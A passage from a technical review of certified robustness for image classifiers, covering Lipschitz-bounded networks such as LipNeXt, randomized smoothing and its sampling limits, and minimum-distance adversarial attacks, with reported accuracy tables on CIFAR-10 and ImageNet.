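*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that computing a network's true Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. LipSDP, the best known of the tighter bounds, treats all layers jointly in one large optimization problem, and the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of units. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) train networks with a version of this bound. On handwritten digits, their small network had a bound of 9.8 and 97.1% accuracy, compared with 140.6 and 96.5% under ordinary training.

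The bounds remain large for bigger networks. On ImageNet, ul Abdeen and colleagues compare three ways of training a ResNet-18 to keep its Lipschitz constant low, which give bounds of 195,633, 65,464 and 52,546. The second bound comes from their own method and holds only with high probability. A certified radius also depends on the margin, and a network with K = 65,464 would need a margin of about 13,000 to certify a radius of 36/255.

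### Layers that preserve distance

The product bound is tight if every layer preserves distances. Orthogonal matrices do this because they only rotate or reflect their input. A stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of the individual constants.

The activation functions between the matrices should also preserve distance as far as possible. ReLU makes two inputs identical if they differ only in negative values, so it can shrink differences between inputs at every layer and leave smaller margins at the end. Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks often use MinMax instead, which sorts numbers in pairs and keeps all of them. Another option is the absolute value, which changes signs but not sizes. All three functions have Lipschitz constant 1, so the certificate would still be valid with ReLU.

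These restrictions do not in principle prevent a network from learning a complicated boundary. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks built from sorting activations can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired. The proof uses ℓ∞ distances and does not immediately carry over to ℓ2. A later result covers networks with ReLU units and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

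Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of making matrices orthogonal during training:

- A penalty in the loss pulls each matrix towards orthogonality. The matrices end up only approximately orthogonal, so the constant is not strictly 1.
- A parameterization lets training adjust an unrestricted matrix and converts it into an orthogonal one by a fixed formula. The constraint holds exactly, but the network has to evaluate the formula in every layer throughout training.
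- Direct optimization starts from orthogonal matrices and changes the training step itself, so that each update turns the matrix without stretching it.

### From Lipschitz-margin training to LipNeXt

The certificate formula predates the networks that make good use of it. In 2018 Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama introduced Lipschitz-margin training, which uses a loss that trains the network towards a margin large enough to certify a chosen radius. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) computed the layer product during training and added an extra label that is predicted whenever the margin is too small. Much of the later work improved the layers. Cayley layers and SOC (both 2021) convert free parameters into orthogonal convolutions, the first with the Cayley transform and the second with a truncated series for the matrix exponential. AOL (2022) rescales a layer so that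 its constant cannot exceed 1, and SLL (2023) does this for layers with a residual connection. LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), uses a residual block whose constant is easier to bound tightly, and brought fast deterministic certificates to ImageNet for the first time. BRONet (2025) builds its orthogonal layers from reflections and uses a loss that stops rewarding margins that are already large.

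LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) optimizes orthogonal matrices directly. Its training algorithm removes the part of each update that would stretch the matrix, then multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. Computing that rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but the steps are small enough that the algorithm can approximate it with a few terms of a series. The approximation errors accumulate, so the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one at the end of every pass through the data.

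LipNeXt also has no convolutions, the sliding filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter on a single channel preserves distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position and mixes the result with its orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

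The table gives the percentages that Hu and colleagues report for networks trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. "Clean" is ordinary accuracy, and the last three columns are certified accuracies.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
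| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, large | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The small LipNeXt and BRONet are about the same size, so they are the fairest pair to compare. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is higher than BRONet's by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 but the lowest clean accuracy in the table.

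As of early October 2026, the best deterministic results on CIFAR-10 seem to come from a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with additional images from a generative model. It classifies 92.7% of the test images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. More than half of the test images are therefore classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.42, or about 0.8% of the diameter of the input space.

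ImageNet is much harder, with far more classes and larger pictures. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two customary radii, each with 2 billion parameters:

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% (BRONet with generated images) |
| 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% (LiResNet) |

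Most of the progress is at the larger radius, which is more common in work on randomized smoothing. At 36/255, LipNeXt gains half a point over the best BRONet, with more than twenty times as many parameters. However, LipNeXt did not use generated images, and without them BRONet certified 37.6%.

### How the results scale

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 on a 400-class subset of ImageNet. In a 32-layer LipNeXt, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% at a width of 1,024 to 26.2% at 2,048 and 30.0% at 4,096, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%. At a fixed billion parameters, 32 layers gave the best result.

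On CIFAR-10, the amount of training data limits the benefit of a larger network. The large LipNeXt in the table has higher clean accuracy than the small one, but it certifies fewer images at 72/255 and 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network learns large margins on its training images that do not carry over to new ones. Adding generated images to the training data raised the large network's certified accuracy more at larger radii, by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255.

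Doubling the network again, from 256 to 512 million parameters, both with generated images, added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at radii of 72/255 and 108/255. Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy. At that rate, steady gains require exponentially more images, and Brau and colleagues doubt that this can continue indefinitely.

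### The price in clean accuracy

Chiron and colleagues tested how much the constraint reduces accuracy by training Lipschitz-bounded versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and different values of K. The ordinary network's accuracy of 93.0% is the baseline.

| K during training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
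| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

A low K keeps the scores so close together that the network cannot become confident about any image and fits even the training data poorly. Clean accuracy keeps improving as K increases. Certified accuracy improves at first but then collapses, because margins that are small relative to K are enough to make the loss low. Chiron and colleagues' method adjusts K after every pass through the data until the network's confidence matches its accuracy. K settles near 35 whatever its starting value, and the network reaches 86.6% clean and 34.5% certified accuracy. A well-calibrated network therefore does not necessarily have large certified radii.

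The other main control is the radius used in the training loss. A typical loss subtracts √2·K times this radius from the correct label's score, so an image counts as learned only when its margin exceeds that amount. Training with a larger radius tends to widen the margins of images the network classifies easily, but the network may then misclassify difficult images it would otherwise have got right. When Chiron and colleagues subtracted 3 from the correct label's score, certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose from 34.5% to 63.1% and clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 76.9%.

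Hu and colleagues set the maximum training radius to 1.5 times the radius they wanted to certify. For their two ImageNet networks, which target radii of 36/255 and 1.0, the maximum is about 0.21 and 1.5. The network trained for 1.0 has 16 points less clean accuracy. It labels only 41.0% of the images correctly, so its certified accuracy is at most 41.0% at any radius, just below the 41.2% that the other network achieves at 36/255. A table of the best results at each radius can therefore combine figures from several networks, and no single network necessarily achieves them all.

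The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 92.7%, almost equal to the ordinary ResNet-18's 93.0%. The Lipschitz constraint may still reduce accuracy, because LipNeXt was trained with generated images and has many more parameters, which would probably help an ordinary network too. Whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable depends on limits to what robust training can learn, which these experiments do not establish.

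### How far the proof reaches

The main technical gap in these deterministic, input-by-input proofs is rounding. Murray tested Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier with three ordinary trained networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 images. He found false certificates, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, he searched for images that would refute a certificate and found none.

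The result changed when Murray assumed an attacker who can edit the network's weights. He edited the digit network to include huge constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors on a computer. The edited network kept 98.3% accuracy and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of them Murray found another image within 0.3 that received a different label. The same method produced 370 false certificates for CIFAR-10 (7.9% of those issued). Murray's corrected certifier adds a proven bound on the rounding error to the margin an input needs to be certified. It rejects all the certificates his searches refuted and still runs in milliseconds.

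None of these certificates apply to networks trained without the constraint. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and the bounds for other ordinary networks are usually too loose. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) tries to address this by estimating the constant locally. Its detector, which refuses suspicious inputs, rejected at least 99% of successful attacks on ImageNet. Detections are certified only where the estimate is known to be high enough, and elsewhere the protection is empirical.

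In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, the network with K = 128 had certificates at a radius of 0.141 for under 1% of images, but a strong attack with a budget of 0.5 failed on 32.8% of all images. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced 87.0% clean accuracy and 61.9% accuracy under the same attack. Of the Lipschitz-bounded networks in that comparison, only the one with K = 128 matched or exceeded this clean accuracy, and none matched the accuracy under attack. The adversarially trained network may well have larger stable radii, but its K is unknown, so its margin does not give a certified radius.

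## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certified radii for networks whose Lipschitz constant is unknown. It certifies the network's majority vote over copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. Each class's share of the vote changes slowly as the input moves, even where the network's output changes sharply, so the method works with networks of any size and design. However, it needs thousands of network evaluations per input.

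### The procedure

Let *p* be the probability that the network gives the leading label to a noisy copy of the input, where every number in the copy receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. No formula gives *p* for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the network on about 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
2. Run it on a new and much larger batch, usually 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and count how often it gives that label. The batch has to be new because a label that leads in a small sample may owe part of its lead to luck.
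3. Compute a lower bound on *p* from the count. The bound exceeds the true *p* with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above ½, insert it for *p* in the formula below to get the certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

$$r \;=\; \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the value below which a share *p* of the standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for *p* = 0.5 and 2.33 for *p* = 0.99, so in the latter case σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16. If the network gave the leading label to 99,000 of 100,000 copies, the lower bound on *p* would be slightly below 0.99, which would reduce the radius by about 0.02.

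This formula treats all other labels as a single rival. A longer one uses the runner-up's probability *p*₂ as well:

$$r \;=\; \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

The formula that uses both *p* and *p*₂ can certify an input even if the leading label has less than half of the vote. With σ = 0.5, *p* = 0.45 and *p*₂ = 0.20, it gives a radius of 0.18, while the shorter formula gives none. But it requires bounds on several probabilities that all hold at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that some earlier papers divided the allowed failure probability, α, incorrectly among these bounds. Dividing α by the number of labels is safe, but on ImageNet, with 1,000 labels, it leaves only 0.000001 for each. Their method merges unlikely labels into groups, so it needs fewer bounds.

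### Why the vote is stable

When the input moves from *x* to *x′*, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The network assigns the same label to each point as before, but the copies land in some regions more often and in others less often. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote changes little.

The proof looks for the arrangement of labels that would cost the leading label the most votes. This worst case places the rival labels where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise that ratio rises steadily in the direction of the move, so the worst arrangement has a flat boundary perpendicular to it. Cohen and colleagues compute the leading label's probability for this boundary, which gives a lower bound for every network:

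$$p(x') \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The right side stays above ½ as long as the move is shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*). In the example with σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the leading label keeps at least 91% of the vote after a move of 0.5 and at least 63% after a move of 1.0. The bound falls to 50% at 1.16, which is the certified radius.

A larger radius cannot be guaranteed from σ and *p* alone, because a linear classifier can have the same *p* and change its vote at exactly this radius. A real network's boundaries are rarely arranged in the worst possible way, so its vote may remain stable well beyond the certified radius. Delattre and colleagues attribute part of the gap between certified and observed robustness to the fact that the standard certificate does not account for how smooth the underlying network is near the input, and another part to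 overly cautious confidence intervals.

Noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves an ImageNet image by about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, and its component along any single direction is only about σ. An adversary moves the image in one direction, so the certified radius is a small multiple of σ, and its formula does not include the number of dimensions. Cohen and colleagues argue that σ can still increase with resolution, because a larger picture of the same scene remains recognizable under stronger noise.

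### How smooth the vote shares are

The inequality also holds with *x* and *x′* exchanged, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. This quantity plays the same role as the margin in a Lipschitz-bounded network, and dividing it by its Lipschitz constant, 1/σ, gives the certified radius again.

The slope of Φ is never more than 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so the probability *p* itself satisfies

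$$|p(x')-p(x)| \;\le\; \frac{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The constant is 1.60 for σ = 0.25, 0.80 for σ = 0.5 and 0.40 for σ = 1. The probability can change this fast only near *p* = ½. At *p* = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, its rate of change is at most about 0.05 per unit. Using the constant of 0.80 everywhere would therefore certify a radius of only 0.61 in the example, about half the radius from the formula with Φ⁻¹.

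These bounds hold with certainty for every network and every input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sampling is needed only to estimate *p*. Since *p* lies between 0 and 1, its constant has the same units as L in the catastrophe bounds, although *p* is a share of votes and not a probability of safety.

### The sampling ceiling and the computing cost

Even if all the noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on *p* stays below 1. With N unanimous copies, the bound is α<sup>1/N</sup>, because any smaller *p* would produce a unanimous vote with probability below α. For N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) note in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this limits the certified radius to about 3.8σ. With N = 10,000, the limit is about 3.2σ.

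More samples raise this ceiling slowly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million. In practice, certifying a larger radius requires a larger σ, and the extra noise makes the images harder to recognize. With 100,000 samples, σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any network, and σ = 0.5 cannot certify 2.0.

Certifying an image this way is also far slower than checking a Lipschitz certificate, which takes milliseconds. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate from Cohen and colleagues' figures that certifying one ImageNet image took about 110 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, needed 14 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image even with a newer processor and only 10,000 samples, partly because their classifier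 runs a second network to remove noise.

### Making networks withstand the noise

The theorem applies to any network, but the certificate is useful only if the network classifies noisy images correctly, which an ordinarily trained network usually doesn't. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5. Its accuracy fell to zero in more than three quarters of the classes but was 98% in the best one, so the vote must have given almost every image the same label. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 reduced the median per-class accuracy from 78% to 10%.

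Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images. Denoised smoothing, introduced in 2020, places a separate denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to the denoiser and classifier combined as one network.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, but for smoothing, the certifier chooses the step whose noise level matches σ and removes all the noise at once, which is faster and avoids accumulating errors. Using pretrained networks without further training, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points more than the best earlier method.

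The denoiser's output still differs from the original image, sometimes enough to confuse the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that leads to especially misleading outputs and trained the classifier on those outputs.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracies in percent. Except for dual smoothing, each row uses the best σ for each radius, so a single row can combine results from several classifiers.

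| Data and method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training on noisy images (2019) | 43 | 22 | – |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion denoising without retraining | 57.0 | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, dual smoothing (2025) | 45.3 | – | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10, denoising with training on difficult noise (2025) | 62.8 | 46.6 | – |
| ImageNet, training on noisy images (2019) | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| ImageNet, diffusion denoising without retraining | 64.4 | 52.4 | 24.0 |
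| ImageNet, dual smoothing (2025) | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| ImageNet, denoising with training on difficult noise (2025) | 74 | 64 | 40 |

The rows for diffusion denoising without retraining come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, which retested the method. On ImageNet it used only σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, which may be why its figure at a radius of 0.5 is below Carlini and colleagues' 71%. Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for the 19% at a radius of 2.0, but that radius is above the sampling ceiling for σ = 0.5 with 100,000 samples, so the value was probably σ = 1.

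Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest ImageNet figures in the table, but they tested only 100 images, so a result of 64% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 54% to 73%. Their comparison with a version of Carlini and colleagues' method that also retrains the classifier is more informative. That version certified 59% at a radius of 1.0 and 39% at 2.0, so training on difficult noise added five points at the smaller radius and one at the larger. They claim a new state of the art, but their ImageNet comparison includes only the two versions of Carlini and colleagues' method. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already certified 53.0% at a radius of 1.5, close to the 56% that Hedayatnia and colleagues report.

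The best σ depends on both the radius and the image. On ImageNet, diffusion denoising with σ = 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 52.4% at a radius of 1.0 and zero at 2.0, while σ = 1 had 37.4% and 24.0%. Dual smoothing uses a second network to choose σ for each image. It certifies that choice too, because the stability proof compares votes that use the same noise. The certified radius is the smaller of the distance over which σ stays the same and the distance over which the label does. The resulting classifier has non-zero certified accuracy at all three radii, but the best single σ for each radius does better. Dual smoothing takes about 60% longer than standard smoothing.

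At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz-bounded networks. LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 37% for smoothing in 2019 and 48.0% for dual smoothing. Size is unlikely to explain the gap, since LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters and the dual method's networks have fewer than a billion in total. A more likely explanation is that smoothing leaves the network unconstrained and can use pretrained components. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where the largest LipNeXt certifies 68.6% at a radius of 0.28 and Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 69.6% at 0.25.

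Even these larger radii are small when every pixel value may change. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers ℓ∞ changes of only about 0.66/255, and covering 2/255 takes a radius of 3.04. At a radius of 3.0, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of the images, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 29% of their 100 images.

### Why average radii mislead

Many papers summarize a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, the mean over all test inputs, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Sun and colleagues prove that this average can be arbitrarily large for a classifier that gives every input the same label. Every noisy sample gets that label too, so only the sampling ceiling limits the radii, and that ceiling rises without bound as the number of samples grows.

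They compare this trivial classifier with one that has *p* = 0.9 for the correct label on every input. The test set has two equally common labels, so the trivial classifier is right half the time. With σ = 1, the order changes with the number of samples:

| Samples per input | Average radius, same label always | Average radius, *p* = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
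| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With 100,000 samples, the trivial classifier's average would be about 1.9, while the other's could never exceed 1.28.

The average also gives a lot of weight to improvements on inputs that are already easy. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and any increase that leaves *p* below ½ adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that this affects how researchers train networks. On CIFAR-10, the methods with the highest averages gave networks with more inputs at *p* near 1, but also more at *p* near 0, than ordinary training on noisy images did. In one such method, easy images influenced the network's weights about four times as strongly as hard ones, whereas in ordinary noisy training they had less than half the influence of hard ones.

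To test whether neglecting hard inputs could explain the progress, Sun and colleagues modified ordinary noisy training to neglect them deliberately. They dropped hard images, showed the network easy ones more often and selected noise that pushed *p* for the easy images even closer to 1. The network achieved the highest average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at the time. They recommend reporting the distribution of *p* over the test set instead of the average radius. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius is not inflated by a few huge radii, but it does not show which kinds of input lack a certificate.

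### Shrinking decision regions

Mohapatra and colleagues show another drawback of large certified radii. A decision region is the set of inputs that receive a particular label. If regions with other labels surround it, noise added to an input near its edge often moves that input outside, so the smoothed classifier's region is smaller than the original network's. With enough noise, most noisy copies land outside even when the input is at the centre, and the smoothed classifier never assigns that label.

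In high dimensions, smoothing can shrink even very large decision regions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so noise with σ = 0.5 almost always moves an input by about 27.7. If a region were a ball of radius 25 surrounded by one other label, the smoothed classifier would assign that other label even at the ball's centre, although the radius is nearly half the diameter of the input space. Real decision regions are not balls, and training on noisy images reshapes them, but Mohapatra and colleagues prove that such training does not always prevent the shrinking.

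They also measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with networks trained and smoothed at the same σ:

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correct images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

The mean radius of correctly classified images increases throughout, even as the classifier becomes almost useless for some classes. At σ = 1, it recognized 68% of ships but only 22% of cats. If the labels were an agent's actions, smoothing could remove an action that is needed only in a small set of situations.

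### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

Lipschitz certificates are deterministic, so apart from rounding errors, a worst-case safety argument can use them directly.

A standard smoothing certificate is valid with probability at least 1 − α for each input. Only the noise is random, so the guarantee covers unusual and even adversarially chosen inputs, provided that the certifier draws fresh noise after the input is chosen. If a safety argument relies on T certificates, the probability that any of them is invalid is at most T·α. With α = 0.001 and 10,000 inputs, this bound exceeds 1 and is useless. With α = 10<sup>−8</sup>, the chance of any invalid certificate among a million is at most 1%, and the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify falls only from 3.8σ to about 3.6σ. Smoothing can therefore support a worst-case argument, as long as the system acts on the certified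 vote and the argument allows for this small failure probability.

Some faster methods give a weaker guarantee. Park and colleagues train a surrogate network to predict the vote share from the clean image in one pass. They run the usual sampling procedure on a separate set of calibration images and record how far the surrogate's predictions exceed the sampled lower bounds. They use these errors to choose one correction, which they subtract from every later prediction before computing the radius. On their test sets, the certified accuracy was within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing's. The time saved exceeds the time spent training the surrogate after about 100,000 queries.

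The correction is valid with high probability for a new input drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images. This probability is an average over inputs, so the failures may be concentrated on one kind of input. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, state this limit for their own method, which uses a proxy, a test that needs little compute, to approve inputs as stable. Their guarantee bounds the average share of inputs that the proxy approves even though a perturbation has changed their label. An adversary may perturb the inputs, but the original inputs must resemble the calibration data. With a permitted error rate of 5%, the guarantee could still hold if the proxy failed on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the data.

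On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of the images, compared with 70.1% for standard smoothing. It replaced the certificate's 1,950 forward passes with one, although finding the majority label still took 50. When the system ran the full certificate on every image the proxy rejected, it approved 72.4% but saved only a little more than half the computation.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated passes through the full network by replacing most of it with a linear approximation around the input. The researchers report speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and claim that their certificates remain formally valid. Their confidence interval accounts for errors in sampling from the approximate model. A worst-case argument also needs a proven bound on how much that model's votes can differ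 from the real network's.

A guarantee that holds only on average over inputs cannot support a worst-case argument about the particular situation an agent is in. Adding up failure probabilities would at best give a guarantee for a run whose inputs all come from the calibration distribution. Very small failure rates also require a lot of data. Park and colleagues would need about 100 million calibration images for their correction to fail at a rate of at most 10<sup>−8</sup>. An agent in an unfamiliar situation would still have no guarantee, because that situation may not come from the calibration distribution.

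## Upper limits on the stable radius from attacks and impossibility proofs

Certificates give only a lower bound on the stable radius, while successful attacks give an upper bound. Impossibility proofs limit how stable any classifier can be across all possible images and what a learning algorithm can achieve with a given amount of data.

### How a minimum-distance attack works

A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. There are far too many nearby images to try them all, so most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's scores change fastest. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe one such attack, APGD<sub>min</sub>, which works roughly as follows:

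1. It estimates the distance to the nearest boundary as if the network were linear around the image, and uses the estimate as its first search radius.
2. It moves the image in a direction that favours a wrong label, then pulls the result back inside the search radius and the valid range of brightness.
3. If the network now gives a wrong label, the attack records the distance and shrinks the search radius towards the shortest successful distance so far. Otherwise it enlarges the radius.
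4. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, 500 in their experiments, and returns the closest misclassified image it has found.

Anyone can check a successful attack by running the network on the image it returns, but a failed attack may only mean that the search stopped too early or followed an unhelpful gradient.

Scionis and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several attacks, starting them from different random points and aiming some at particular wrong labels. For each image they keep the shortest distance found, so extra computation can only tighten the limit. The share of images whose shortest distance exceeds *r* is an upper bound on true robust accuracy at *r*. The same distances give this bound for every *r*, whereas AutoAttack tests only one radius per run.

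### Measured attack distances

Ordinarily trained networks have very small stable radii. Chiron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 failed almost completely under attack at 0.5. Training the network with label smoothing or focal loss, which reduce overconfidence, did almost nothing for its stability. Its accuracy under the same attack was only 0.57% with label smoothing and 0.13% with focal loss.

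Adversarial training helps much more. Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 robust networks for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. The table shows the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly under AutoAttack and under the strongest combination of attacks that Scionis and colleagues used.

| Data and distance | Network | AutoAttack | Combined attacks |
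|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks (best of 20) | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Network with the largest drop | 64.2 | 62.7 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Best of ten | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | Network with the largest drop | 20.3 | 15.5 |

Spread evenly over the image, both distances change each number by about two brightness levels. All ten ImageNet networks were trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Training on ℓ2 attacks would probably raise their ℓ2 figures, as it did for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 attacks was less accurate under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, at 44.0% compared with 57.4% for the one trained on ℓ∞ attacks.

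The ranking of the networks also depends on the distance. At a distance of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ attacks scores 70.3% and one trained on three kinds of attack scores 58.9%, but the first falls behind the second at larger distances. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 distances, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

The area under the curve of accuracy against distance measures stability without requiring the choice of a single distance. It equals the mean attack distance if misclassified images count as zero. Scionis and colleagues compare it with the mean they would get by choosing the most stable network for each image. The best CIFAR-10 network reaches 82% of that ideal and the best ImageNet network 86%. No single network is the most stable on every image, but choosing the best one for each image would increase the mean distance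 by only about a fifth.

### How much of the gap comes from the certificate

Chiron and colleagues certified their networks at a radius of 0.141 but attacked them at 0.5. Any adversarial example within 0.141 is also within 0.5, so accuracy under a strong attack should be at least as high at 0.141 as at 0.5. The table combines this limit with the certified and clean accuracies to give the possible range of accuracy under attack at 0.141.

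| K during training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 55.9–63.1% | 0–7 |
| 4 | 62.1% | 62.1–78.2% | 0–16 |
| 16 | 47.2% | 47.2–85.5% | 0–38 |
| 32 | 30.8% | 41.9–86.7% | 11–56 |
| 128 | 0.8% | 32.8–88.6% | 32–88 |

For K = 1, the certificate and the attack differ by at most seven points at this radius, so both are within seven points of the true share of stable images. For K = 128, they differ by at least 32 points, so either the certificate fails to certify many stable images or AutoAttack fails to find many adversarial examples.

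The results of Scionis and colleagues suggest that the certificate accounts for most of the gap for K = 128. On CIFAR-10 their stronger attacks lowered AutoAttack's ℓ2 figures by at most 1.5 points, and AutoAttack would have to be off by more than twenty times that much to explain the gap. A loose certificate is more plausible, because K has to cover the steepest change in the scores anywhere in the input space, while the scores around a typical photograph may be much flatter.

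The attacks are less reliable on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues tested their combination of attacks on 13 networks they had not used to choose it, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. Accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 1.5 points lower on average than with AutoAttack, but up to 4.8 points lower on ImageNet. All the attacks in their collection rely on gradients, so comparing them with one another would not reveal a weakness they all share. Scionis and colleagues warn that a network with misleading gradients could appear more stable than it is.

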